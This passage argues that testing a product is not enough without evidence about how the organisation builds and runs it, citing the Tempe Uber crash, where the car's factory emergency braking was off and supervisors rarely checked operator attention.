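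They also argue that testing a product isn't enough without evidence about how the organisation builds and runs it. The Tempe crash supports this. Testing Uber's driving software alone would not have revealed that the car's factory emergency braking was off, or that supervisors rarely checked whether operators were watching the road.
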